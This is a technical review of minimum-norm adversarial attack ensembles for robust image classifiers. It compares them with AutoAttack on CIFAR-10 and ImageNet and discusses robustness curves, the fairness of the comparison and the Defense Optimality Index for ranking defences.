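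Scionis and colleagues added a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. AttackBench had to run Auto-PGD at about ten values of ε for each image, while the new version adjusts ε during a single run, much as Pintor and colleagues do in FMN.

The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so if the radius falls from 0.04 to 0.03, the step shrinks by a quarter. At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example it has found. Ordinary Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss instead. Under ℓ1, the attack keeps the sparse steps and exact projection of ℓ1 Auto-PGD.

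The table shows how the 12,000-query ensembles divide their queries, adding together each attack's ordinary runs, restarts and targeted runs.

| Norm | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, Auto-PGD 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

The ensemble here gives none of its queries to DDN, which came first under ℓ2 in AttackBench, and a quarter to ALMA, which missed the top five there on CIFAR-10. An attack's average score is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to an ensemble, although the two studies also used different models.

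### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and ten for ImageNet (I1 to I10). They built the ensembles on 17 of them and held out the other 13 for testing, with 1,000 images for each model and norm.

They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the optimality score, which covers the whole robustness curve, and on robust accuracy at the usual budgets. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, these budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average optimality scores on the held-out models, multiplied by 100, and the number of those models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

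| Norm | AutoAttack, score | 4,000 queries, score | 12,000 queries, score | Matched or beaten, whole curve | Matched or beaten, usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles have the clearest advantage under ℓ2. At the usual ε, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points more than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points more on ImageNet. The largest difference was on model I3, which had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. I3 was adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, not ℓ2 ones.

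Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual ε, by an average of 0.2 points. The ensemble tied it on four models and beat it only on C10, by two images. Most of AutoAttack's wins were also small, but on I6 it fooled the model on nine more images than the ensemble did.

AutoAttack has no standard version for ℓ0. The 12,000-query ensemble scored between 98.1 and 99.8 on the held-out models under ℓ0, but the frontier is easier to match because the ℓ0 pool contains only three attacks.

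### How fair the comparison is

The 12,000-query ensemble used more computation than AutoAttack did at any single ε. AutoAttack averaged at most 7,566 queries per image on any of the 30 models, and at most 7,006 on the held-out ones. Unlike AutoAttack, a minimum-norm ensemble can't stop at the first success on an image, because a later attack may find a smaller perturbation.

The 4,000-query ensemble is a fairer comparison with AutoAttack at the usual ε. Under ℓ2 it did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models. Under ℓ1 it did so on only two, although it used more queries than AutoAttack on every model. Much of the ensembles' later advantage under ℓ1 therefore comes from extra computation.

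AutoAttack can also need far fewer queries than these figures suggest. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested AutoAttack with parts removed. On a WideResNet-28-10, the two Auto-PGD parts left 67.8% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ after 1,440 queries per image. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the total to 6,683 queries without fooling the model on any more images. This appears to be the same network as held-out model C19, on which the new ensembles also left 67.8%, with at least 4,000 queries.

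The baseline may come to need even less computation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes an untargeted version of Auto-PGD that needs little computation and is almost as effective as the targeted one. It begins with the cross-entropy loss.

The ensembles seem much more efficient for computing the whole curve, because AutoAttack has to run again at each ε. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each model, which could easily take tens of thousands of queries per image.

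They then joined AutoAttack's ten points with straight lines. Where a curve is convex, falling quickly and then levelling off, a straight line between two points lies above it. For example, if robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 1, 30% at 1.5 and 20% at 2, a line through the outer two points gives 35% at 1.5. This makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is, while the ensembles' curves come from measured distances and need no such lines. Where a curve bends the other way, the straight line makes AutoAttack look stronger than it is.

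Under ℓ∞, the average scores differ by only a third of a point, so this error could account for several of the ten wins. It can't explain the ℓ2 results at the usual ε, because Scionis and colleagues ran both methods directly there.

The frontier comes from the researchers' own pool, and several of them also worked on FMN, σ-zero or AttackBench. On any one model, the formula ranks two attacks by the areas under their curves, and the frontier only sets the scale and the largest ε included, so the choice of pool has a limited effect on the comparison. But a score of 99.6 doesn't mean that the ensemble is within 0.4% of the true minimum.

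The ensembles' scores on held-out models and training models differed by less than 0.4 points. However, nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or code library as one of the training models. The result is therefore good evidence that the ensembles work on other models of familiar kinds, but weaker evidence that they would work on a new kind of defence.

The main gap is models that mask their gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Melis and colleagues tested a k-Winners-Take-All model that is not among the 30. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack fooled it on 75.6% of images, and adding Square Attack, which uses no gradients, raised this to 86.5%. The pool could include gradient-free attacks, since the algorithm needs only a distance for each image and a query count.

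No other group appears to have published a test of the ensembles by early October 2026, though the code is public.

### Rankings that change with ε

The argument for looking at the whole curve predates these ensembles. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing robustness figures at a single ε with curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much the choice of ε can matter. They tested small CIFAR-10 networks that earlier researchers had trained in different ways. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ for four of these networks.

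| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that two curves can cross any number of times, so no fixed set of ε values is guaranteed to reveal every change in the ranking. They measured the curves with ordinary projected gradient descent, so a stronger attack might change where some of them cross.

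Scionis and colleagues found similar changes among stronger models, which they ranked with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Some of these changes in rank are weak evidence about robustness. At a very small ε, models rank nearly as they do by clean accuracy, so a model that gives up clean accuracy for robustness will start low and climb as ε grows. Several models also have nearly equal robust accuracy, and with 1,000 images a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is only a few images. The number of places a model moves would be more informative if reported with the differences in accuracy.

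### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models over the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues turned the idea of an attack frontier around. For each image, they took the largest distance that the ensemble had to go on any of the models. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index of a model is

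$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{area under the model's robustness curve}}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}$$

Both areas run up to the ε at which the defence frontier reaches zero. Every model's curve has reached zero by that point, so the index ranks models by average perturbation size, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in 2015, but with far stronger attacks. Adding a new model to the pool can lower the other models' scores, but it can't change their order.

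An average can hide what happens at small budgets. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool one model on four images have sizes 3, 3, 3 and 3, and those that fool another have sizes 1, 2, 4 and 9. The defence frontier is 3, 3, 4 and 9, so the first model scores 0.63 and the second 0.84. The second model ranks higher, although a perturbation of size 2 can fool it on half the images but can't fool the first model on any.

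The published rankings contain real cases of this kind. The table compares six ImageNet models under ℓ∞.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255, AutoAttack | DOI × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 75.0 |
| I9 | 53.8% | 83.9 |
| I10 | 53.0% | 82.0 |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5 |
| I2 | 46.0% | 65.9 |
| I1 | 45.2% | 74.1 |

I3 ranks first at the usual ε but fourth by the index. I4 trails I3 by 2.6 points at 4/255 but has a larger area, so I4 is probably more robust at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues mention only one pair of models, I1 and I3, whose curves cross beyond the usual ε under ℓ∞, but these figures suggest there are others.

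The more useful ranking depends on which perturbation sizes a tester cares about. The index gives equal weight to every ε up to a limit set by the hardest image on the most robust model. Risse and colleagues argue that a tester still needs some way to tell small perturbations from large ones, especially when curves cross. In their sample of CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes were 0.27 apart under ℓ∞, or about 69 of the 256 pixel levels. A perturbation of that size can turn one of these images into the other, in which case the model should change its label.

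Earlier scores that cover many perturbation sizes required the same choice. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* warns that too narrow a range can reverse conclusions about robustness, and recommends the widest range in which people can still recognise the images. MultiRobustBench, a public ranking of CIFAR-10 models, uses nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. A cap based on recognisability would make the Defense Optimality Index easier to interpret, but someone would have to choose it.

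The index is more informative when one compares a model's scores across norms. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

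C6 has the highest ℓ∞ score of all 20 CIFAR-10 models but is in the bottom half under the other three norms. C9, which was trained against three norms at once, does worse than C8 under ℓ1 and ℓ2. An ℓ∞-only leaderboard would rank C6 far above C8, although C8 is more robust under the other three norms.

### Rejecting a weak model early

The 4,000-query ensemble is often enough for ranking models. Of the eight rankings, one for each combination of dataset and norm, six had exactly the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and the other two changed only slightly.

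Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by testing new models with fewer queries. A tester who has already measured one model with 12,000 queries can test a new candidate with 4,000. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it is already below the first model's everywhere, the tester can reject the candidate. In their example, under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 queries is entirely below C6's after 12,000.

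They conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size. This is slightly too strong, because C6's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack could lower it. The gap between the two models is so large that this is unlikely to change their order. But if C6 masked its gradients, its curve could be far too high, and the tester might reject C9 when it is the better model.
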